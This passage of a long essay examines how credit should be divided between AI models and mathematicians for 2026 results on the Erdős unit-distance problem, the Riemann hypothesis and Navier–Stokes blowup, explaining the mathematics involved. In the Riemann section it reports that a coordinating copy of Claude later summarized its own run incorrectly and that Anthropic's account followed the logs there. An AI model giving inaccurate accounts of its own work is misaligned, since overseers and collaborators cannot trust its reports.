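When Erdős raised the problem in 1946, he proved an upper limit as well as the lower one that his grid gives. Two circles of radius 1 cross at most twice, so any two points have at most two common neighbours at distance 1, and he used this to show that there are at most a constant times n^(3/2) pairs. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the exponent to 4/3 in 1984, and nobody has lowered it since. The model's proof of May 2026 raised the lower limit, which refuted Erdős's conjecture but did not answer his original question of how many pairs are possible. By July, mathematicians knew only that the best exponent lies between about 1.036 and 4/3.

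Terence Tao's post *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), on his blog What's new, explains why the model's approach works. Each construction uses a number field of some degree D and t ordinary primes, all of roughly the same size T. The set has roughly n = T^(Dt/2) points, and each point has roughly 2^(Dt/2) = n^(log 2/log T) others at the right distance, so there are about n^(1 + log 2/log T) pairs. The exponent depends only on the size of the primes. In a fixed field, a larger set needs more primes, so T has to grow and the gain in the exponent shrinks toward zero, which gives Erdős's bound. If the degree grows instead, the same few primes are enough for a set of any size, and the gain stays.

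The proof needs many numbers of length exactly 1. Each chosen prime splits into conjugate pairs of factors, and picking one factor from every pair gives a huge number of products of equal size. Every such product is a number in the Gaussian integers, but in a larger field it may only be an ideal, a kind of generalized number. Ideals fall into a finite number of classes, so if there are far more products than classes, many products must share a class. The ratio of two products in the same class comes from a number, and dividing that number by its conjugate gives one of length 1. Alon and colleagues trace this step to an idea of Philippe Michel, Kannan Soundararajan, Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used it for a different purpose, which needed only one such number.

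The number of classes must therefore not outgrow the number of products. In the 1960s, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich supplied the infinite towers of fields needed for this, in which the number of classes grows at most exponentially with the degree. The chosen primes must also split at every level of the tower. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already built towers in which infinitely many primes do so, and the model used a weaker form of their argument. Hendrik Lenstra had also used such towers outside number theory, to build error-correcting codes, and others had used them to pack spheres.

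The nine mathematicians identify letting the degree grow as a novel ingredient. They also write that the proof relies crucially on ideas that one may, "at least in retrospect", attribute to the earlier authors. That qualification matters because nobody knew in April that these papers were the relevant ones.

### Is recombination discovery?

The model learned these techniques from writing that people had worked hard to make usable. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, reports that training on published papers and online forums worked worse than AI companies had hoped, so the companies had to commission new material from mathematicians. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, adds that the models depend on theories that mathematicians have "painstakingly built and rebuilt over the centuries". Victor Wang, one of the nine, wonders whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna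 imagined that an AI might one day use their papers to get headline results, possibly making money for someone else.

The model's paper also failed to cite some closely related work. Melanie Matchett Wood points out that if a human had written it, readers would assume that the author did not know the earlier work and had come up with the ideas independently. Readers cannot assume this of a model, which is in some sense familiar with all of the earlier work.

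These are good reasons to cite the earlier authors, but not to call them the discoverers. Erdős's grid depends on knowing which numbers are sums of two squares, and in how many ways. Number theorists, starting with Fermat, had worked that out long before 1946, and nobody says Fermat discovered the grid bound. Daniel Litt mentions Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, a well-known problem in computer science, as another case where a short, clever argument settled an old question. Huang's main tool was a nineteenth-century theorem about the eigenvalues of matrices. If combining known results disqualified the model as a discoverer, it would disqualify Erdős and Huang too.

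Mathematicians sometimes want to share credit with their predecessors. Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture in the early 2000s, turned down a million-dollar prize partly because he thought Richard Hamilton, who developed the method, had contributed at least as much. But Hamilton developed his method with the conjecture in mind. Golod and Shafarevich were not thinking about unit distances, and nobody else connected their work to that problem in the next sixty years. They deserve credit for the towers, but it is hard to see why they would deserve it for the counterexample.

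Even if *A Discovery by Accident?* is right that a model cannot judge its own combinations, that lowers the model's share of the credit without raising anyone else's.

### What would count as a new idea

When Timothy Gowers first heard about the result, on a video call, he thought the model had proved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, and he spent the evening adjusting to the possibility that it would soon be "all over for mathematicians". He was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved it. Guth and Katz had solved a related problem by bringing unexpected tools into geometry, and those tools then helped to solve many others. A proof of the unit-distance conjecture seemed to need a similarly major idea. Gowers could more easily imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things until one worked, though he did not say that this is what happened.

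Collas's standard is even higher. He thinks the constructive half of mathematics is deciding which definitions are worth making, and he compares disproving a conjecture to pruning a branch that grew in the wrong direction. In August he wrote that no system was making such choices yet, though he knew of nothing that would prevent one from doing so. He also quotes a study that found that models' research ideas cluster around "bridge-like opportunities and synthesis methods" more than the ideas in human papers do. The unit-distance proof fits this pattern well.

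But most published theorems by human mathematicians would fail both standards, because few papers introduce a definition that lasts, and fewer still bring in tools on the scale of Guth and Katz. It would be fairer to judge an idea by whether it surprised people who already knew all the ingredients and whether it let them do something they could not do before.

The unit-distance idea passes the first part, as the comments by Sawin and Tsimerman show. It also passes the second, but less impressively. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, which held that for any set of numbers, at least one of the set of pairwise sums and the set of pairwise products must be very large. They found sets of real numbers for which both are smaller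 than expected, but the question for whole numbers remains open. Sawin, however, found serious obstacles to extending the method to the distinct-distances problem or to unit distances in three dimensions. Bloom thinks the result shows that number theory has much more to say about such problems than anyone suspected, but he regrets that it did not bring the new geometric tools that a proof of the unit-distance conjecture would probably have required.

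How surprising a result seems also depends on the order in which people find things. After OpenAI's announcement, somebody used Anthropic's Mythos model to find a weaker construction that needs less number theory. In it both the degree and the number of primes grow, and the exponent is 1 + c/log log log n, between Erdős's and OpenAI's. Tao can easily imagine a history in which this version came first, as a fairly natural change to Erdős's grid, and somebody then improved it to the full result. The full result would then have taken two moderate steps instead of one large one.

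In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), many agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro later worked on the problem without internet access, carrying partial results and failed attempts from one round to the next. After 15 rounds they had a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof. This suggests that any strong model could have found the idea given enough time. But the researchers already knew that a counterexample existed, and if their instructions revealed this, the agents started with what Gowers considered an unusually valuable hint. It also does not count against the first discoverer that others could follow, since the same is true of most human discoveries.

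### Thurston and the argument from understanding

The argument from understanding applies wherever the ideas came from. People who make it usually cite William Thurston, a Fields Medallist who wrote a 1994 essay on what mathematicians accomplish. In the passage that Collas quotes, Thurston compares counting theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes, and says, "What we are producing is human understanding." He applied this to the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved in 1976 with a very long computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy over it arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

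Tao made a related point about AI on 8 November 2025 in *Discussion*, a thread that Buzzard (2025) started on the Lean community's chat forum. He wrote that people looking for a proof try different strategies, compare their attempts with earlier work and learn from what fails. Most of this benefits only the people doing it, but some of it affects how they write the proof, including the notation and the order in which they introduce things. A machine-generated proof, he wrote, can pass every test "yet lack the penumbra of additional insight and understanding".

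Eric Vergo replied that a model working with Lean leaves a record of every attempt, error and change of plan, whereas people forget and chalkboards get erased. Tao agreed, saying that when he used AlphaEvolve, the intermediate attempts were in some ways more interesting than the final results. Timothy Chow was less convinced that more records would help, since publishing every failed approach can make an argument harder to follow.

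So the value Tao described need not disappear, but somebody has to preserve it. The public version of the unit-distance reasoning, OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, is only a summary. The nine mathematicians noticed that the model had used towers whose degrees are powers of 3, although powers of 2 are slightly simpler, and they could not tell why. They could have asked a human author, but here their only clue was a line in the chain of thought mentioning "nuisances" that might affect the simpler towers.

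By August 2026 Tao was making a stronger version of the argument. He described problem solving as five successive jobs: finding a proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. A proof that no human can properly explain, he wrote, "should be viewed as incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". He suggested authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it.

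He worries that AI speeds up the five jobs by different amounts, so that proofs will pile up faster than anyone can verify them, and verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up readably. Current models tend to dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the interesting ones, and even very polished text can remove the signs of struggle that show a reader where to slow down. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people were posting AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that "no human has read" and that nobody was going to read. In November the problem reached the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous theorem affected. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent user of Lean, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

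In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that proofs are special because a reader can in principle check one without taking anybody's word for it, and that this requires a proof people can grasp and share. They are right that running Lean is not the same as following an argument. But anybody with a computer can run Lean, so the reader trusts a program rather than the author's word.

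A discovery can still be complete when too little of the thinking behind it has been shared, as Thurston's career shows. In the 1970s he proved so many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians began advising students to avoid the subject because he was "cleaning it out". He came to think that he had not explained enough of the thinking behind his results, and when he moved on to three-dimensional spaces he put much more effort into teaching people how he saw them. Something similar may be happening with the Erdős problems. Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen of them, has stopped trying because he sees "no point anymore". But nobody concluded that Thurston had not discovered his theorems about foliations, even though he could have done more for mathematics.

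### The work of simplifying AI proofs

Since October, mathematicians have been competing to make AI proofs shorter and clearer. The competition has moved fastest on Landau–Siegel zeros, where they posted a series of simpler versions within weeks of OpenAI's proof. Several people used models to adjust the argument that Green had obtained from Astra, and Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, reduced it to three pages. He told critics that he had wanted to use more elementary tools and that the shorter length was a side effect. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who wrote another version, told Quanta Magazine that he generally does not read AI papers directly. He asks a model to explain the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and goes back with questions when he gets stuck.

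The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far too long for anyone to read in full, and at the end of November the work of explaining it had barely begun. McBurnett lists the first attempts. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published a 265-page explanation, then a 45-page outline of a shortened proof by Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University wrote a 73-page account that specifies which steps are still taken on trust. Bartosz Naskręcki made an interactive map of the argument with links to the Lean code.

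The unit-distance proof was much easier to understand. The nine mathematicians could present the whole argument in a few pages, and Wang says that if it had been longer, people might have been less willing to spend time on the details. So whether anyone understands an AI proof depends partly on its length and on how many experts have time to study it, and it would be odd if those things decided whether the model had made a discovery.

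### Does an explanation earn a share?

In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues that mathematics should aim to advance public knowledge and understanding, not to give researchers a rewarding experience. He disagrees with colleagues who think the slow human search is the point of mathematics. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could find a cure within weeks using AI, but say that what really matters is the understanding they gain from their own experiments. He is mainly arguing against the proposal to keep AI away from certain problems, but his argument also implies that a theorem counts as progress whether a person or an AI finds it.

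The proof about Landau–Siegel zeros is a good example for him. Number theorists knew that if such zeros existed, several other important statements would follow, including the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal, who had spent decades trying to rule the zeros out, said of this line of reasoning, "It's all moot now," and he did not need a simplified proof to know that.

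The comparison with cancer is less convincing for theorems whose main value lies in their methods. A patient can benefit from a drug without knowing how it works, but a mathematician usually needs to follow a proof to adapt it to another problem. Juhász seems to accept this, since he defends AI results on the grounds that others can study and generalize a checkable, human-readable proof. The Lean version of the Riemann proof was checkable but not readable in that sense.

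People who explain AI proofs mostly do not claim credit for discovering them. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service support and is one of the most active contributors to Bloom's website, simplifies and generalizes the arguments that models give him, and says his final proofs are easier to read. He still thinks most of the credit for many of his recent papers should go to AI, because "the ideas involved were ideas I did not come up with myself". That seems right, since someone who explains an existing proof did not cause it or supply its decisive idea.

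But an explanation can also contain new discoveries. After reading the model's proof, Sawin saw that one prime was enough where the model had used many. His later refinement gave the first exponent that was more than negligibly above 1, whereas the exponent in the nine mathematicians' simplest version exceeds 1 by only about 6 parts in 10^38. Sawin deserves credit for both improvements, just as he would if a person had written the original proof.

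If explaining a proof earns credit, though, models will earn some of it. Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex wrote Rubinstein's long explanation at his direction, Claude drafted Adriazola's, and it took a model to find the simpler unit-distance construction that Tao used to connect Erdős's grid with OpenAI's towers. Collas avoids this problem by using "understanding" to mean human understanding throughout, but that leaves open whether a person or a model produced the explanation that people understood.

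## Who contributed what to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Almost everything known outside Anthropic about how Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis comes from the four-page statement that Alpöge posted on 20 November 2026. It contains a timeline, a sketch of the argument that few people outside number theory could follow, and remarks on which ideas were his and which were Claude's. Those remarks are hard to understand without some of the mathematics.

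### The hypothesis

The zeta function begins as a sum over the whole numbers, ζ(s) = 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ⋯. At s = 2 the sum is π²/6, about 1.645, and at s = 1 or below it grows without limit. Leonhard Euler noticed that the function is also a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p^(−s)), for each prime p. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains that this works because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. The function therefore carries information about how the primes are distributed.

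Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function ζ(s) for complex numbers s = σ + it, where σ and t are real and i is the square root of −1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on (the trivial zeros) and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the other zeros lie on the line σ = 1/2. Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalized hypothesis, which makes the same claim about the nontrivial zeros of Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function used to study primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

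The zeros are related to the primes through the von Mangoldt function Λ(n), which equals log p when n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise. From 20 October, Alpöge and Claude worked with the sum of Λ(n)(X/n − 1) over all n up to X. The formula X log X − (1 + γ)X + log 2π, where γ is about 0.577, closely approximates this sum. At X = 10, the sum is 9.11 and the formula gives 9.09.

Each non-trivial zero adds a wave to the error, and the wave's height grows like X^β, where β is the zero's real part. If all these zeros have real part 1/2, the error stays within about 0.046√X, which is 0.15 at X = 10. A zero with real part 0.6 would eventually push the error past any constant multiple of √X. Because the waves swing both up and down, a proof only has to bound the error from above.

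Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), presents the proof as one hard estimate of this kind followed by two well-understood steps. The estimate is that for suitable combinations of such sums, the error stays below X^(1/2 + 9ε), with ε as small as one likes, throughout intervals that start arbitrarily far out. A zero with real part above 1/2 would make the error exceed that bound. The zeta function's symmetry pairs each zero of real part β with one of real part 1 − β, so real parts below 1/2 are impossible too.

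### Stepanov's method

Mathematicians had long before proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, which are number systems built from polynomials instead of whole numbers. In its simplest form, it says that when x and y come from a finite number system with q elements, the number of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + x + 1 differs from q by at most a constant times √q. André Weil proved this in the 1940s, Sergei Stepanov found a much more elementary argument for curves in 1969, and Pierre Deligne later proved a far-reaching extension.

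Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity. The polynomial (x − 1)³ has only one zero, at x = 1, but that zero has multiplicity 3 because the factor x − 1 occurs three times. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity. Stepanov built a polynomial of fairly low degree D with a zero of multiplicity at least m at every solution of the equation. If there are N solutions, then mN ≤ D, so N is at most D/m.

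Raising the multiplicity m improves the bound at first, but it also raises the degree. Up to constants, the bound exceeds q by m + q/m. For q = 10,000, this excess is 1,010 at m = 10, 200 at m = 100, and 1,010 again at m = 1,000. The excess is smallest at m = √q, which gives the √q in the theorem.

The method does not transfer easily to ordinary primes. A zero has multiplicity m when the polynomial and its first m − 1 derivatives all vanish there, but whole numbers have no variable to differentiate with respect to. In the extract Mowshowitz reproduces, Alpöge writes that "multiplicity is hard to find over the integers" and compares finding it to differentiating whole numbers.

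### From 6 October to 16 November

The timeline starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced what Alpöge calls a Stepanov determinant (a determinant is a single number computed from a square table of numbers). This was probably part of OpenAI's proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist, because Alpöge says he immediately recognized OpenAI's argument about those zeros as Stepanov's method without multiplicity.

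The starting point was therefore also the work of an AI system, from a rival company. Alpöge praises "the good taste of the people at OpenAI" for including the argument although another one gave a stronger result. If the argument came out in the mass release, among hundreds of papers, taste may have played little part in its inclusion. But many people read that proof in October, and Alpöge saw it as the weakest case of a method that might prove the Riemann hypothesis.

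According to the timeline, the next step came on 9 October and concerned elliptic curves with extra symmetries, such as y² = x³ − x. For about half of all primes p, applying a natural form of differentiation p times on such a curve gives zero, up to multiples of p. This step looks like a search for something that could replace a derivative.

The step dated from 19 October is easier to follow, and it seems to be the "toy setting" that Alpöge mentions in the statement. He says that one of the two ideas in the toy setting made one of the great triumphs of number theory very simple, and elsewhere he mentions having a "sign-only proof of Weil and Deligne".

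1. Let t be a function that assigns to each of the q elements a value between −1 and 1, and let M be the sum of those values. For the equation y² = f(x), take t(x) to be 1 if f(x) is a non-zero square, −1 if it is not a square, and 0 if f(x) = 0. Then the equation has exactly q + M solutions, so the goal is to show that M is no larger than about √q.
2. Take k variables and link each to the next in the expression x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + ⋯ + xₖ₋₁xₖ. Let N be the sum of the products t(x₁)t(x₂)⋯t(xₖ) over all choices that make the expression zero.
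3. Fourier analysis, which breaks functions up into waves, turns the condition "the expression is zero" into a sum of q waves. This gives the identity qN = M^k + R, where M^k comes from the wave of frequency zero and R from all the others. A standard inequality, applied once for each link in the chain, shows that R is at most q^((k + 3)/2) in size.
4. Geometry shows that qN and M^k have opposite signs. Their difference is R, so neither can be larger than R, and taking the k-th root gives |M| ≤ q^(1/2 + 3/(2k)).

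The exponent is 0.55 with 30 variables and 0.505 with 300. It approaches 1/2 as the chain gets longer, as the theorem requires. The sign is the only difficult input.

To do something similar for ordinary primes, Alpöge and Claude replaced the links with theta lifts. A theta function is an infinite sum of waves, such as the sum of e^(πin²τ) over all whole numbers n, and has many hidden symmetries. Functions with such symmetries are called automorphic forms, and each belongs to a particular group of symmetries. A theta lift converts an automorphic form for one group into an automorphic form for another. It multiplies the form by a theta function of two sets of variables and integrates over one set, much as a Fourier transform uses a wave to convert one function into another. In a chain of theta lifts, the output of each lift is the input of the next.

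Alpöge says the toy setting "led us to examine" such chains, because each lift seemed to serve the same purpose as multiplicity in Stepanov's proof. They first got multiplicity 2, using a determinant of a kind he had been searching for. After that he was confident that more lifts would give more multiplicity. They still had to choose the number of lifts, and Claude suggested √X for a sum over primes up to X.

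For primes up to a million, the chain has 1,000 lifts, and it grows with X, whereas number theorists usually work with one lift or a few at a time. But the best multiplicity in Stepanov's own argument is √q, so √X is the natural guess for anyone who takes the analogy seriously. Alpöge adds, "what else could it be?", which suggests that he agrees.

He writes that he was out of his element by this stage because he has little mastery of the automorphic forms that the longer chains need. The timeline ends on 16 November with the generalized hypothesis. Alpöge says the proof came together late on a Sunday night, which would have been 15 November, and that he then messaged Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to ask whether he could announce it.

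If the timeline is right, the route to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took 41 days from first entry to last. Marcus and Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, whose article Torres summarizes, both wrote that Alpöge had worked with Claude for months. That is true of the collaboration as a whole, which goes back at least to July, when Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find the Jacobian counterexample.

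### The division of labour

| Stage | Who did it, as far as the evidence goes |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing the problem | Alpöge |
| Choosing the line of attack | Mostly Alpöge, starting from OpenAI's proof |
| Finding the decisive idea | Shared: Alpöge linked OpenAI's proof to Stepanov and moved from the toy setting to the right real one, and Claude set the length of the chain |
| Working out the details | Almost entirely Claude |
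| Checking | Lean, with volunteers who ran several independent checkers |
| Explaining | Unfinished, with many people and models at work on it |

The Riemann hypothesis was an obvious problem to choose because it is the most famous in mathematics, but deciding to attempt it in October 2026 took insight. Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Claude was no more hopeful. In a forecast reproduced by Mowshowitz, it gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Although a forecast is different from an attempt, a model that thinks a problem is hopeless seems unlikely to pick it unprompted.

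The decisive idea is the hardest contribution to attribute. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of imitating multiplicity by a chain of theta lifts. In the statement, Alpöge gives Claude less credit. He writes that the ideas in the toy setting "led us" to the chains, and the only suggestion he attributes to Claude alone is the length. He also mentions "tens" of comparable moments but doesn't describe the others, any of which might have mattered as much.

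This proof has no single step comparable to letting the degree grow in the unit-distance proof. The work would not have started in this form if nobody had connected OpenAI's proof with Stepanov's method. The sign-only argument suggested the chains, and the estimate would presumably fail without a chain of the right length. Alpöge writes that he "had" the sign-only proof, which could mean that he found it himself or with Claude.

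The evidence is much clearer on who worked out the details. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the Lean release has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, and Maier reports that it contains no comments. Alpöge admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument, and he apologizes that where Claude is the expert he is more or less paraphrasing a summary that "might make zero sense".

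Line counts exaggerate this contribution, though. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that on 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. That is less than half a percent of the original length. Alpöge suspects that some of the "strange suboptimal choices" in the argument were his own.

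The explanations so far are least complete at the arithmetic estimate, which depends on the theta lifts. Michael Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces the estimate to thirteen hypotheses in classical language and proves none of them outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation of everything around the estimate but not of the estimate. Both follow the Lean proof, so the estimate is not in doubt. But the least understood part of the proof is still the one where Claude worked furthest from Alpöge's expertise. Mathematicians are keen to close that gap. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

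Alpöge's statement also mentions people other than himself and Claude. He thanks 17 by name and promises to do so properly later, but does not say what each of them did. They include Ralph Furman, who worked with Alpöge to examine the zeta-zero bound that Claude had found in August, and Jarred Sumner, who had started the run that found it.

### How far to trust the statement

This account comes from one participant, who works for the company that sells the model. The announcement came one day after Anthropic's first day on the stock market, and Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) appeared the day after that. Alpöge calls the timing "horrible" but says he had to respect a constraint and that the cynical explanation is false. Whatever the reason for the date, Anthropic benefits if readers believe that Claude did most of the work.

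Alpöge has the opposite personal interest, because a mathematician who solves this problem would normally want the credit. He gives much of it away and admits that he cannot explain parts of his own proof, which is fairly believable because it is embarrassing for an author. His claims to have set the direction deserve a little more caution because they favour him.

Claude wrote the first version of the timeline, which is a less obvious problem because models can be wrong about their own sessions. Alpöge says Claude provided a rough timeline "after a thorough search", presumably of their files and conversations, and that he expects to correct some of the descriptions. Anthropic published an account of the August run based partly on the complete logs. In two marked places, the account follows the logs because the copy of Claude that coordinated the work had later summarized events incorrectly.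 Nobody has published a comparable check of the November timeline.

The Lean files offer some independent support for the timeline. The sum that the timeline dates to 20 October is the one Naskręcki plots in his atlas, so that entry describes something the proof uses. A GitHub user has also tried to match each entry to parts of the code, grading the matches from clear to weak. Such comparisons can confirm that the steps are in the proof, but not their dates or whether a person or a model first proposed them.

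Alpöge has not disclosed how much compute the work used, how many agents took part, or how many approaches failed. He calls the model only "Claude", but Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it was an internal model. If so, no outside mathematician could have repeated the work at the time, however good their ideas.

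### How others read his role

In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), wrote that Alpöge, perhaps more than any other individual, had "proven adept at sculpting AI to prove new theorems". He guessed that this was due to both skill and access to better models and more compute, but did not know how much each contributed. Other mathematicians at Anthropic presumably had similar access, which suggests that skill, or at least the decision to try, mattered. But the comparison is loose, because nobody outside the company knows what those colleagues were working on or how much compute each could use.

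Calegari also argued that Alpöge was not claiming intellectual credit in the traditional sense, and that he had "discovered" the proof almost literally, like someone who finds the right book in a library of all possible books. When a reader objected, Calegari agreed that the image unintentionally suggested a lack of agency and added, "The truth is I don't know how to judge Levent's achievement." The objection was fair, because the proof would be no easier to find in such a library than the nonsense around it, and Alpöge's account is mostly about how he and Claude knew where to look.

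Tao said that Alpöge, "using an internal AI model", had generated the proof. The Lean community blog congratulated only Alpöge. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, also says Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude's assistance, but thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realized AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. He compares it to Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 and which experts first took for a mistake and later admired. The comparison fits the suggestion of √X better than the whole proof, because Alpöge had helped bring the work to the point where only the length of a chain remained to be decided.

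Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Calegari, who quotes the remark, disagreed, because a proof can now exist before anybody understands it, and he saw no reason to throw this one away. They disagree mainly about responsibility. Tao saw an advantage in the proof having a human author who can help others digest it. The author can do this for the overall plan, but will often have to ask Claude about the chains of theta lifts, which anyone else can also do.

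### Which view the case supports

This case does not support machine discovery if that means people did little more than set the problem. By Alpöge's account, a person found the starting point and kept choosing the direction for at least the first two weeks. The case gives much stronger support to a weaker version of the claim, because Claude supplied an important idea and carried out the hardest part of the proof in a field where its human partner was not an expert.

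That last fact is also a problem for the view that an expert directed an instrument. Alpöge's expertise explains the choice of Stepanov's method and the toy setting, but it explains much less of what happened once the work moved into mathematics he did not know well. In one footnote he refers to the parts in which "my vague intuition worked out due to Claude's technical mastery". Doctoral supervisors sometimes direct students who know more about the task than they do. That is real work, but supervisors do not usually get sole credit for the thesis.

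Earlier mathematicians have a stronger claim to credit here than in the unit-distance case. Stepanov devised his method to prove a form of the Riemann hypothesis, so his position resembles Hamilton's with the Poincaré conjecture. The proof also relies on an unusually wide range of earlier work. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, from Kakaes's article, as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Still, Stepanov's method had been available for 57 years, and until this autumn nobody had made it work for the ordinary primes.

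Some of the missing evidence probably exists already. If Claude could search for the dates, there are records, and Anthropic could publish an account based on them, as it did for August. Alpöge also says he replaced a "stream-of-consciousness" version of the story with the timeline after a mathematician he trusts advised him to get to the point. The longer version would be more useful for deciding who deserves credit.

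Even logs would not show what Claude could have done without Alpöge. Anthropic could test that by giving the October version of its internal model, from before the proof was public, only OpenAI's Siegel proof and a request to prove the Riemann hypothesis, with the same compute that Alpöge had. If the model failed, Anthropic could add his contributions one at a time, starting with the link to Stepanov, then the sign-only argument, then the move to theta lifts. The point at which the model began to succeed would be better evidence of his share than any account he or Claude could write.

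## How much human input went into the Navier–Stokes proof

Outsiders have to rely on one participant's account of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but they have two accounts of the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026, from people who were competing with each other. OpenAI described how its agents found the proof, and Tristan Buckmaster described what the company had told him and Alpöge about it. Much of their dispute concerns where one approach to the problem came from, so this section explains the mathematics first.

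### Blowup and smooth forcing

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. If u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure and ν the viscosity, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side contains the pressure, the friction between neighbouring parcels, and an outside force f, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The condition ∇ · u = 0 means the fluid keeps its volume. A solution blows up if the motion starts smooth and the speed somewhere grows without limit within a finite time. "Smooth" means that a quantity and all its derivatives have no jumps or infinities.

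Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the prize problem, which can be solved by proving any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force never breaks down, either in infinite space (A) or in space that repeats periodically (B). Under statements C and D, some smooth starting motion and some smooth force lead to a breakdown in those same two settings.

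*Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, OpenAI's 166-page manuscript containing the proof, points out that Statement C would be easy to prove if the force did not have to be smooth. One could write down a motion that blows up and calculate the force f it requires, but that force usually becomes infinite along with the speed.

An invented equation with one unknown, du/dt = u² + f, illustrates how a solution can become infinite while the force f stays smooth. Suppose u should become infinite at t = 1. Choosing u = 2/(1 − t) requires f = −2/(1 − t)², which also becomes infinite. Choosing u = 1/(1 − t) + (1 − t) requires f = −3 − (1 − t)², which is smooth. At t = 0.99, du/dt is 9,999 and u² is 10,002.0001, so f is only the difference, −3.0001. For a fluid, the huge terms and their derivatives have to cancel like this at every point in space.

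### An infinite cascade of layers

After 2013, most people looking for blowups started from computer simulations and then proved that the errors were harmless. In his 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Diego Córdoba supervised in Madrid, Luis Martínez-Zoroa introduced a method that needed no computer. Córdoba has joked that he has Martínez-Zoroa instead of AI, according to Quanta Magazine.

The method is easiest to see in the Boussinesq equations, which describe a fluid with warm and cold regions under gravity. In *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing*, Alpöge and Buckmaster start with cold fluid above warm fluid. This is unstable, because a warm parcel that drifts upward enters colder surroundings and rises further. They then add a small temperature ripple with a very short wavelength, and the instability makes it grow.

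A ripple can be tiny and still be steep. The construction lets a ripple of frequency λ grow to a height of about λ^(−7/8), giving it a gradient of about λ^(1/8). At λ = 10⁸, the height is 10⁻⁷ and the gradient is 10. That gradient is the unstable background for the next ripple, which has a far shorter wavelength. At λ = 10¹⁶, the height is only 10⁻¹⁴, but the gradient is 100.

Each ripple also grows faster than the last, at a rate proportional to the square root of the gradient beneath it. If the gradient quadrupled every time, each stage would take half as long as the one before, and infinitely many stages would together take twice as long as the first. At the end of that time the gradient would be infinite but the temperature still finite. Martínez-Zoroa calls this an "infinite cascade".

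A ripple confined to a small region does not solve the equations exactly, so the force f has to make up the difference. Each layer's error is smooth, but the sum of infinitely many errors may not be, because each derivative multiplies an error of frequency λ by about λ. An error of size 10⁻²⁰ at λ = 10⁸ has a second derivative of about 10⁻⁴ and a third derivative of about 10⁴.

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, with various co-authors, had found blowups for several equations, but always with a force that was not perfectly smooth, so their results fell short of the prize problem.

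| Equation | Smoothness of the force |
| --- | --- |
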